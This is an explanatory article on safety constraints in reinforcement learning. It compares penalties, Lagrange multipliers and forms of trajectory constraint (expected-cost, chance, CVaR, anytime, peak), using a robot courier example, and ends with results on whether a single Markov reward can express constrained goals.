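# Safety constraints on whole trajectories in reinforcement learning: penalties, reward shaping and Lagrange multipliers

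## Rewards, costs and constraints: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists applications including playing games, controlling robots, cooling data centres and fine-tuning large language models. Reward alone seldom covers everything the designers care about. A delivery robot, for example, should be fast but should also not hit anybody. To handle such a safety requirement, designers usually either subtract a penalty from the reward for every violation, or set a separate limit on violations and let the training procedure adjust a penalty until the robot stays within the limit.

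Both approaches are simplest when each step is safe or unsafe by itself. Many safety rules instead apply to a whole run, such as a monthly spending limit, a ban on following one particular step with another, or a cap on the share of runs that end in an accident.

### States, actions and returns

The learner, or *agent*, interacts in steps with everything outside it, the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the current *state*, a description of the situation, and picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a single number, and enters a new state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this loop with a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The state is the robot's battery level, high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and on a low battery it can also go back to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for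 each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and it needs rescuing. The robot has to learn which actions are correct using only these rewards, some of which arrive long after the decisions that led to them.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs (defined below) in one run. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It usually gives a probability to each available action in each state, so the can-collecting robot might recharge on a low battery nine times out of ten and search the tenth time. A policy like this is *memoryless*, meaning its probabilities depend only on the current state and the time step. A policy can also depend on the whole run so far.

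The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory, and the agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, meaning the average over many runs. If runs can go on for ever, this total may be infinite. Designers therefore often shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts for $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run ends at the next step. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, which is rarely a good idea. Bista's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd of users earns the most immediate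 reward, but when its battery is nearly empty, the drone does better over the whole mission if it leaves to recharge. When all runs have the same known length, $\gamma$ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these parts together. It consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions,
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$,
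- a reward function $r(s, a)$,
- a distribution over starting states,
- a discount factor $\gamma$, or a fixed number of steps $H$, or both.

The name comes from the *Markov property*, which means that, given the current state and action, the next state and reward don't depend on anything earlier. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. For the can-collecting robot, the battery level is enough if nothing else affects what happens next. But if a motor that has overheated once is more likely to fail, the state also has to include whether the motor has overheated.

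The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that, because of this property, an agent in an MDP can act optimally without using history or randomising. Some policy with one definite action per state (and per time step, if runs have a fixed length) does at least as well as any other policy.

### Costs, budgets and feasible policies

A *constrained MDP* (CMDP) is an MDP that has, in addition to the reward, a *cost* $c(s,a)$ at each step and a *budget* $B$, the largest total cost allowed. The cost could be energy, seconds of delay, or 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a theory of one controller with several objectives, such as low delay, few losses and high throughput.

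For runs of a fixed length $H$, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a clean version of the formula. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, $R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t$ for its return and $C(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t$ for its total cost. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the trajectories that a policy $\pi$ produces. The problem is then to find the policy that solves

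$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le B.$$

The goal is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below the budget. If there are several requirements, each has its own cost function and budget. Discounting conventions vary. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts both reward and cost, while *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the costs.

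A policy is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint, and only feasible policies are compared on reward. An exercise in Bista's textbook has one policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and another with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy because its return is higher. With a cost budget of 8, the first policy is infeasible, so the second is selected.

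Sometimes no policy is feasible, for instance when even the lowest-cost route to the goal exceeds the budget. With a single constraint, this is easy to check in principle. Finding the policy with the lowest expected cost is an ordinary MDP problem, and if that policy exceeds the budget, every policy does. The check can become much harder if the designer requires a policy that never randomises. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that deciding whether such a policy can satisfy the constraints is NP-hard in general, so no fast algorithm is known that works in all cases.

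Banning randomness can also reduce the achievable reward in a CMDP, unlike in an MDP. The post shows this with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. In terms of costs, an agent that starts on the left can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent that starts on the right stays there, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which offsets costs from other runs. The budget for expected cost is 0. Suppose three quarters of runs start on the left. Always moving right gives an expected cost of $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, which is over budget. Never moving is feasible but gives an expected reward of only 0.25. Moving right from the left state a third of the time gives an expected cost of 0 and an expected reward of 0.5, twice that of the best feasible policy without randomness.

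The constraint in this standard form limits an average, the expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues, who review seven common ways to write a safety constraint, count this one among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to the fact that expected total cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so methods for one carry over to the other. However, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* points out, a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

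### Two ways to put a cost into the reward

With a *fixed penalty*, the designer picks a weight $w$ on the cost $c$ before training and replaces the reward $r$ with $r - w\,c$. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise the result. If $w$ is 5, a step that earns 3 points at a cost of 1 counts as −2. The new objective doesn't include the budget, so whether the trained policy stays within the budget depends on $w$, which designers often settle only after several full training runs.

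A *Lagrange multiplier*, written $\lambda$, takes the place of $w$ but changes during training. The procedure repeatedly measures the expected cost of the current policy, compares it with the budget and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - B)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Say $\lambda$ is 2, $\eta$ is 0.5 and the budget is 1. If runs currently cost 3 on average, $\lambda$ goes up to 3, and violations weigh more heavily in the next round. If runs cost less than the budget, $\lambda$ comes down, though never below zero. Bista describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, an argument for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, note that a fixed penalty is the special case $\eta = 0$, in which the price never moves.

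The policy and the multiplier pull in opposite directions, and together they aim at a solution of

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Bigl(\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - B\bigr)\Bigr).$$

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* presents the discounted form of this problem as the typical way to solve a CMDP. A duality theorem gives conditions under which the best value of this problem equals that of the constrained problem.

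### The courier

A robot courier makes two deliveries every day, taking either a shortcut or the main road for each. The shortcut earns 1 point and has a 50% chance of an incident, such as a scrape against a parked car. The main road earns 0 points and never leads to an incident. The courier keeps its point even if there is an incident, and an incident on one delivery doesn't change the odds on the other. There is no discounting, so the day's return is the number of shortcuts taken.

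The rule allows at most one incident per day. The state records only which delivery is next, not whether an incident has already happened that day.

| Policy | Expected points per day | Share of days that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always shortcut | 2 | 25% |
| One shortcut a day | 1 | 0% |
| Never shortcut | 0 | 0% |
| Shortcut first, then again only if there was no incident | 1.5 | 0% |

Always taking the shortcut breaks the rule when both trips go wrong, which happens on $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$ of days. The policy in the bottom row, "shortcut until incident" for short, earns 1 point on the first delivery and a second point on the half of days when the first delivery has no incident, for an average of $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ points. Its second shortcut may still end in an incident, but that would be the only one that day, so the policy never breaks the rule.

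No policy that always keeps the rule can do better than 1.5. After an incident on the first delivery, the courier has to use the main road, because taking the shortcut again would break the rule half the time. A courier who starts the day on the main road can earn at most 1 point.

The "shortcut until incident" policy needs memory. Its choice of road on the second delivery depends on whether there was an incident on the first, which the state does not record. A memoryless courier can only take the shortcut with some probability $p_1$ on the first delivery and some probability $p_2$ on the second, regardless of what happened on the first. It therefore breaks the rule on a fraction $p_1 p_2 / 4$ of days. This fraction is zero only if $p_1$ or $p_2$ is zero, so a memoryless courier that never breaks the rule earns at most 1 point a day.

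The courier's states and rewards form an ordinary MDP, in which an agent can do without history, but the cost of breaking the rule depends on history. That cost is 1 for a day with two incidents and 0 for any other day, with a budget of 0, so the expected total cost equals the share of days that break the rule. Whether an incident on the second delivery adds to this cost depends on whether the first delivery had one, and nobody can compute that from the current state and action unless the designer adds this fact to the state.

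Counting single incidents instead, at a cost of 1 each and with a budget of 1 a day, fits the CMDP formula but gives a different rule. A courier that always takes the shortcut averages exactly one incident a day, so it is feasible under this budget even though it has two incidents on a quarter of its days.

A designer who could see the whole table would immediately pick the policy "shortcut until incident". A training procedure doesn't have the table and has to find the policy from rewards, costs and whatever the state contains, so the question is which training method will find it.

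## Safety requirements that depend on the whole trajectory

Before choosing a training method, the designer has to turn the safety requirement into a formula, and one English sentence can be turned into several different formulas. "At most one incident a day" might limit the average number of incidents per day, the number on nearly all days, or the number on every day.

### Seven ways to write a limit

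A *per-step limit* caps the cost of each step separately:

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi \quad \text{at every step } t \text{ of every run.}$$

For example, a robot arm must never press with more than 20 newtons. The cap $\xi$ can also change over time, like the speed limit along a route. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, counts such limits among the most common in real applications and among the hardest to enforce. They are hard to enforce partly because the agent has to look ahead, since a car one metre from a wall may already be going too fast to stop. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* therefore distinguishes the states that are safe now from the smaller set from which the agent can stay safe for ever.

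An *expected-cost constraint*, the standard form in a CMDP, limits the average total, $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le B$. A haulage company might allow an average of 50 litres of fuel per trip, even if some trips use more.

An *anytime constraint* applies to the running total at every moment of every run:

$$\Pr\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{t} c_k \le B \ \text{ for every } t\Bigr) = 1.$$

Some safety requirements limit the running total of costs at every step, so a later reduction can't undo an earlier violation. Similarly, if a payment fails on Wednesday because a prepaid card has no overdraft, a refund on Friday doesn't help. If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so checking it at the end is enough.

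A *chance constraint* tolerates violations in a small share $\delta$ of runs:

$$\Pr\bigl(C(\tau) > B\bigr) \le \delta.$$

A *joint* chance constraint limits the probability that a run enters an unsafe state at any point. For example, an airline might accept that 1% of its flights use some of their reserve fuel. Wachi and colleagues say such constraints are quite hard to solve directly, and that most work up to 2024 relied on approximations or extra assumptions. Another approach is to enlarge the state.

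A chance constraint ignores how bad the violations are. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes this into account by averaging the cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. If $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of runs stay at or below, the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du \le B.$$

An ambulance service could require that its slowest 10% of trips average no more than 15 minutes. That average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) estimates CVaR from 100 test runs by averaging the ten with the highest cost.

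A *peak-cost constraint* limits the largest single cost in a run, $\max_t c_t \le b$. It suits tasks such as carrying a parcel with a glass instrument inside, which may survive a thousand small bumps but break if dropped once.

Finally, some rules concern the *order of events*. If event $Y$ must never follow event $X$, the constraint is

$$\Pr\bigl(X \text{ at step } i \text{ and } Y \text{ at step } j \text{ for some } i < j\bigr) = 0.$$

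A kitchen robot, for instance, must not touch the salad after handling raw chicken. Wachi and colleagues mention that some researchers write safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until".

### Where the history comes in

The kitchen rule needs a cost that depends on history. The cost of touching the salad is 1 if the robot has handled raw chicken and 0 otherwise. If the state records only where the robot is and what is in front of it, the current state and action don't determine this cost, so the cost is non-Markovian.

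Anytime constraints, chance constraints and CVaR can all use ordinary per-step costs. For example, a litre of fuel counts as one litre whenever a truck burns it. History still matters because the limit applies to each trajectory's total, so whether the next litre does any harm depends on how much the truck has already burnt.

An expected-cost constraint doesn't have this problem, because the expected total is the sum of the expected costs at each step, and each step adds its own expected cost whatever the other steps cost. Per-step limits don't depend on earlier costs either. A strict cap on the peak is equivalent to a per-step limit, since the largest cost is at most $b$ exactly when every cost is. But a limit on the *expected* peak does depend on earlier costs, because a cost of 5 raises the peak only if every earlier cost was lower.

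A partly hidden state is a separate problem that can occur under any of the seven forms. If the courier's sensors can't detect ice, the courier lacks information about the present. Keeping a record helps less here, because past skids are only evidence about ice, whereas a record of past costs shows exactly how much of a budget is left.

Designers can turn a limit on each run's total into an expected-cost constraint by charging 1 for every run that exceeds the budget, as in the courier's daily rule, but this charge depends on history. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, do something similar with the square of the total cost, which they need for measuring how widely costs vary between runs. If $y_t$ is the cost spent before step $t$, then without discounting step $t$ adds

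$$c_t^2 + 2\,y_t\,c_t$$

to the square. When the courier has an incident on both deliveries, the first adds 1 and the second adds $1 + 2 = 3$, which makes $4 = 2^2$. Two identical incidents contribute different amounts because of what came before. Tangri and Calliess make the cost Markovian again by adding $y_t$ to the state.

### The courier under each limit

Suppose each incident costs the courier 1. A courier that always takes the shortcut has no incident on 25% of days, one on 50% and two on 25%. The average is

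$$0.25 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.$$

A limit of one incident a day on average therefore allows this courier. The table compares it with "shortcut until incident".

| Limit | Always shortcut | Shortcut until incident |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 incident on any one delivery | met | met |
| Expected peak of at most 1 | 0.75, met | 0.75, met |
| At most 1 incident a day on average | 1, met | 0.75, met |
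| More than 1 incident on at most 10% of days | 25%, broken | 0%, met |
| Worst 10% of days average at most 1 | 2, broken | 1, met |
| Never more than 1 incident at any point in the day | broken on 25% of days | met |
| No shortcut after an incident | broken on 50% of days | met |

The per-delivery limit and the peak limit have no effect here, since a single delivery never has more than one incident. The order rule in the last row allows the same policies as the anytime constraint above it, because a courier risks a second incident if and only if it takes a shortcut after the first.

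Lowering the limit on average incidents doesn't solve the problem. Each shortcut earns 1 point and causes half an incident on average, so every policy's average points are twice its average incidents. With a budget of 0.75 incidents, the most any policy can earn is 1.5 points on average. "Shortcut until incident" earns this much, and so does a memoryless courier that takes the shortcut with probability 0.75 on each delivery, but the memoryless courier has two incidents on $0.75 \times 0.75 / 4 = 14\%$ of days. The two policies have the same average points and incidents, so any limit on average incidents that rules out the memoryless courier also rules out the safer policy.

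### Which limits imply which

Wachi and colleagues call one constraint a *conservative approximation* of another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

When costs are never negative, keeping every run within $B$ is the strictest requirement on total cost, because it implies the chance, CVaR and expected-cost constraints with the same budget. A CVaR limit on the worst 10% of runs implies that at most 10% of runs exceed $B$. If more did, the worst 10% would all be over budget, and so would their average. The CVaR limit also implies the expected-cost constraint, since the average over the worst runs can't be lower than the average over all runs.

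Chance constraints and expected-cost constraints don't imply each other. If 1% of a policy's runs cost 10,000 and the rest cost nothing, the policy meets a 1% chance constraint, but its average cost is 100. Conversely, McMahan and Zhu point out that solutions to the expected-cost problem can violate an anytime constraint by arbitrarily large amounts. For example, the average stays within budget if one run in a thousand costs a thousand times the budget and the others cost nothing.

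A sufficiently tight limit on the average does imply a chance constraint, however. Wachi and colleagues show this for visits to unsafe states, because the probability of at least one visit is never more than the expected number of visits. If runs make 0.02 unsafe visits on average, at most 2% of runs make any. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a cost function that enforces such a limit. If the allowed violation probability is $\delta$ and a run covers $T+1$ time steps, an unsafe state has cost $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and a safe one has cost $-\delta/(T+1)$. Keeping the expected total at or below zero then keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$. The guarantee is exact without discounting, but with discounting the violation probability can slightly exceed $\delta$, by an amount that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

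The implication holds in only one direction. If 1% of a policy's runs get stuck in an unsafe state for 100 steps, the average is one unsafe step per run, so the policy violates the limit on the average even though 99% of its runs are safe.

This route to safety greatly reduces the points the courier earns. Each day with two incidents adds 2 to the total, so the share of such days is at most half the average number of incidents per day. To guarantee a share of 2.5% or less from the average alone, the designer has to cap the average at 0.05 incidents. The courier then earns 0.1 points a day, compared with 1.5 under "shortcut until incident".

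Some guarantees for expected-cost methods include a probability that can be mistaken for a chance constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method executes during training meets the expected-cost limit. This probability is over the randomness of the learning process. The paper states explicitly that it does not guarantee that each individual run stays within the limit.

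Wachi and colleagues also prove that a limit on every run's total is equivalent to a per-step limit with a moving cap. Without discounting, the cap is simply the budget that remains:

$$c_t \le B - \sum_{k<t} c_k \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

The courier's cap on the second delivery is 1 after a clean first delivery and 0 after an incident. The proof requires non-negative costs, because otherwise a later negative cost could bring a run that had exceeded its budget back within it. The rewritten constraint still depends on history, since the cap depends on what the run has already cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea while the agent is running. Its method computes a cap for each step from the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context, and changes proposed actions that would exceed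 the cap.

### What average limits miss in experiments

Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its worst tenth of runs averages 100. They also tested trained policies in simulated navigation tasks with the same budget. On one task, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm for expected-cost constraints, had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of runs. On a task that involves pushing an object, their own method had a mean of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier can't correct these high costs in the worst runs, because its update uses only the mean.

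Stricter limits didn't help on the navigation tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested them. They tried four families of methods, one of which added the remaining budget to the state. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. On simulated running tasks, training with a lower average budget produced policies with good returns and safe worst runs, though they did only one training run per setting. They suggest that a method can control the worst runs when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. But at least one method kept the worst runs within budget on every running task, and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results.

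An average of totals also hides single severe events, because a hundred steps that cost 0.1 each add up to the same total as one step that costs 10. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with costs for leaving a central zone and a cost of 10 for failing early. The limit on peak cost was 2. A multiplier method ended up above this limit and earned less reward than their peak-cost method. On a simulated running robot, every method they tested stayed within the peak limit during training, so methods without a peak limit don't always exceed it.

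Limiting the peak cost creates its own difficulty for multipliers. In the paper's small example, an agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5 each time. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4. Continuing even once makes the peak 0.5, so the agent may continue at the first step with a probability of at most 0.8. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues consider policies that use the same probabilities at every step. The best of these within the limit earns 25.7, but the multiplier problem has an optimal value of 64.8. The difference of 39.1 is a *duality gap*, meaning that the multiplier problem's optimal value is higher than any of these policies can earn within the limit.

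The gap disappears if the probabilities can change over time. An agent that continues with probability 0.8 at the first step, and always continues after that, has an expected peak of 0.4. Continuing forever is worth $8/(1-0.9) = 80$, so this agent earns $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 80 = 64.8$. The example therefore shows a limitation only of policies with fixed probabilities.

Tangri and Calliess focus on the spread of costs, which the average leaves out. Their method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high total using only its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For a mean below $B$,

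$$\Pr\bigl(C(\tau) \ge B\bigr) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (B-\mu)^2}.$$

With a mean of 10, a budget of 25 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2, the bound on the violation probability is 1.7%. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, $\sigma$ is 30 and the bound rises to 80%, although the actual violation rate is 10%. Canary requires the bound to be at most $\delta$, which is stricter than the corresponding CVaR constraint. The CVaR constraint is in turn stricter than the chance constraint.

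Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on a walking robot with limited battery use, a navigation task and a grid of ice. The target was a violation rate of at most 2%. Each cell gives the violation rate over the second half of training and the reward.

| Method | Walking robot | Navigation | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |
| CVaR limit | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
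| Direct limit on the violation rate | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| No limit | 69.4%, 1321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on all three tasks but earned substantially less reward. The method that directly limits the violation rate exceeded its limit every time. When only about 2% of runs are violations, this method has very little data on them, whereas estimates of the mean and variance use every run that has any cost.

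The comparison doesn't include a method that limits average cost, so it can't show how often such a method would exceed 2%. They also found that, after training, the walking robot's cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above its mean cost. If costs followed a bell curve, violations would occur about once in a billion runs. The actual rate was about two million times higher. So a mean far below the limit, even together with the standard deviation, was a poor guide to how often runs exceeded the limit.

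A limit based on Cantelli's inequality can also exclude a policy that never breaks the rule. "Shortcut until incident" has a mean of 0.75 incidents and a variance of 0.1875, and the courier breaks its rule at two incidents. The bound on the probability of breaking the rule is $0.1875 / (0.1875 + 1.25^2) = 10.7\%$, so a 2% limit on the bound would exclude this policy.

### When an average is the right limit

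For some harms, only the total over many runs matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever day a factory emits it. A company that replaces tyres across a fleet cares about total wear, and an advertiser with an annual budget can offset an expensive campaign with several cheap ones. A cap on each run would rule out worthwhile runs that exceed it, without reducing any harm that matters.

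The courier's rule might also be of this kind. Suppose incidents are only scratches, and the owner has budgeted for 30 repairs in a 30-day month. A courier that always takes the shortcut averages 30 incidents a month, with a standard deviation of about 4, and earns 60 points. It will go over 30 in many months, but rarely by more than 8. Under the daily rule, the best courier earns 45 points, so the owner would lose 15 points a month to prevent two scratches from happening on the same day, which does no particular damage.

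Average limits are also easier to work with than chance constraints. According to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), this is because whether a policy satisfies a chance constraint depends on the probability of rare outcomes. Wachi and colleagues add that stricter constraints usually mean lower reward, and that the choice depends on how much safety the application needs.

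An average is a poor safety measure when a good run can't make up for a bad one. A hospital can't offset a fatal overdose with a hundred careful doses. The same substance can need different limits in different places. Limiting a factory's yearly discharge may be enough to protect a large lake, but in a small stream, one afternoon above the lethal concentration kills the fish, even if the water is clean for the rest of the year.

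## What a single reward function can and cannot express

Once a designer has written a safety limit as a formula, the easiest way to enforce it would be to build it into the reward, since any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could then handle it. Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. If he is right, every constraint should have a reward function whose best policies are the best policies under that constraint.

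### The argument from randomness

For expected-cost constraints, a short argument shows that a matching reward function doesn't always exist. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, sets it out, drawing on Altman's book:

1. Whatever the reward function, an MDP has an optimal policy that never randomises.
2. Some CMDPs have only randomised optimal policies.
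3. For those CMDPs, therefore, no reward function on the same states and actions has exactly the constrained optimum as its solutions.

Step 1 holds because the value of randomising between two actions is a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

The two-state example from the first section establishes step 2. There, moving right from the left state brings a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, each run that starts on the right offsets a cost of 1, and the expected cost may be at most 0. Write $\beta$ for the chance of starting on the left and $p$ for the probability of staying there. The constraint is then

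$$\beta(1-p) - (1-\beta) \le 0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p \ge \frac{2\beta-1}{\beta}.$$

Staying earns no reward, so the best policy uses the smallest $p$ that the constraint allows. When 75% of runs start on the left, the smallest allowed $p$ is 2/3, and deterministic policies that satisfy the constraint earn at most half as much as the best policy.

Step 3 is easy to check here. A designer can assign any rewards to staying and moving. If one action has a higher reward, the agent should always take it. If the rewards are equal, every value of $p$ is equally good. So no pair of rewards makes $p = 2/3$ the only optimal choice.

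Under the constraint, the optimal policy can also depend on the starting distribution, whereas an MDP always has a policy that is optimal wherever the run starts. In the example, the best probability of staying is zero if at most half of runs start on the left, 1/3 if 60% do, and 8/9 if 90% do. What the agent should do on the left depends on how often other runs start on the right and offset its costs there.

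If a CMDP with $n$ constraints has a feasible policy, it also has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states, according to a result that Szepesvári cites from Altman's book.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply the argument to living things. An animal that must gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget might do best by foraging half the time. They accept that one reward can combine several drives, such as hunger and thirst, if the weights are fixed or depend on context included in the state. But they conclude that no single reward maximised in expectation can represent a constrained goal. This claim is broader than the argument from randomness, which applies only to constrained problems with no deterministic solution. Whether a single reward can represent constrained problems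 that do have a deterministic solution depends on how "represent" is defined.

### What the theorems prove

On the weakest definition, a reward function expresses a task if it makes one desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that this is always possible for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The reward could be 1 when the agent takes the action the policy would take, and 0 otherwise. But the designer has to know the policy already to write such a reward.

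Skalse and Abate's definition therefore requires the reward to rank *all* policies in the right order. Their reason is that training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to compare imperfect policies correctly.

With this definition, they prove that a single Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, can replace several rewards only if the goal is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of them. Their version of a constrained goal ranks policies that miss the limit by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it only by the other reward. No fixed weighted sum produces this ranking, so no single Markov reward can either, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets or that none does. The theorem assumes that the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same.

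Skalse and Abate also prove a theorem about whole trajectories. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, then one return is just a rescaled version of the other, perhaps with a constant added. Adjusting the rewards for individual steps therefore can't make runs with a very high total cost count more than proportionally, as squaring each run's total cost would. Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state. The state then determines the whole history, so the reward can transform the return in any way.

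In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who must convey a task to a learner using only rewards. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey. In one example, there are two states with the same two actions, and the designer accepts only the two policies that take a different action in each state. If both policies are optimal, the two actions must be equally good in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which no Markov reward can convey if the state is only the agent's position.

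The courier has this problem too. Suppose its reward depends on which delivery it is making, which road it takes and whether that delivery has an incident. For "shortcut until incident" to be optimal, the main road must be at least as good as the shortcut on the second delivery if the first had an incident. In all other cases, the shortcut must be at least as good as the main road. But the reward for the second delivery does not depend on what happened on the first, so the two roads must be equally good on the second delivery. Always taking the shortcut is therefore also optimal, even though it breaks the rule on 25% of days.

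Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment, deterministic policies and a reward that ignores history. Under these assumptions, they also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on sets of 200 random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside contrived examples, though randomly chosen sets of policies may not resemble people's goals.

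Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study goals that depend on a policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. An ordinary expected return multiplies each of these frequencies by a reward and sums the results. In a *convex* MDP, the goal can be to minimise any convex (bowl-shaped) function of the frequencies. This covers constrained MDPs, imitating an expert and visiting all states as evenly as possible. They prove that for some convex goals, no fixed reward has exactly the right set of optimal policies. The proof again uses the fact that every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while a goal such as visiting states evenly may not.

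The paper's title refers to a second result, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the reward and updates the policy, then averages the policies from all rounds. With suitable update rules, this average is within about $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the optimum after $K$ rounds, up to a constant factor. In the two-state example, an agent that always moves right in a third of the rounds and always stays in the rest has the correct average, although its policy is wrong in every round. The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't apply if a designer deploys just the last policy.

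### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a person's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to be true. The preferences are between lotteries over *histories*, finite sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, matches these preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

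- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: mixing the same share of C into both A and B doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by that step's discount factor, and has no other effect on it.

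The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that a reward function exists, but computing it may require the entire history unless the fifth axiom also holds.

The theorem also relies on defining one policy as better than another if, from some time onwards, the person always prefers the histories it produces. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural choice but only one of several, and suspect that many others remain to be explored. As an example of such work, they cite a 2025 paper by Ávila Pires and colleagues, whose method can handle goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

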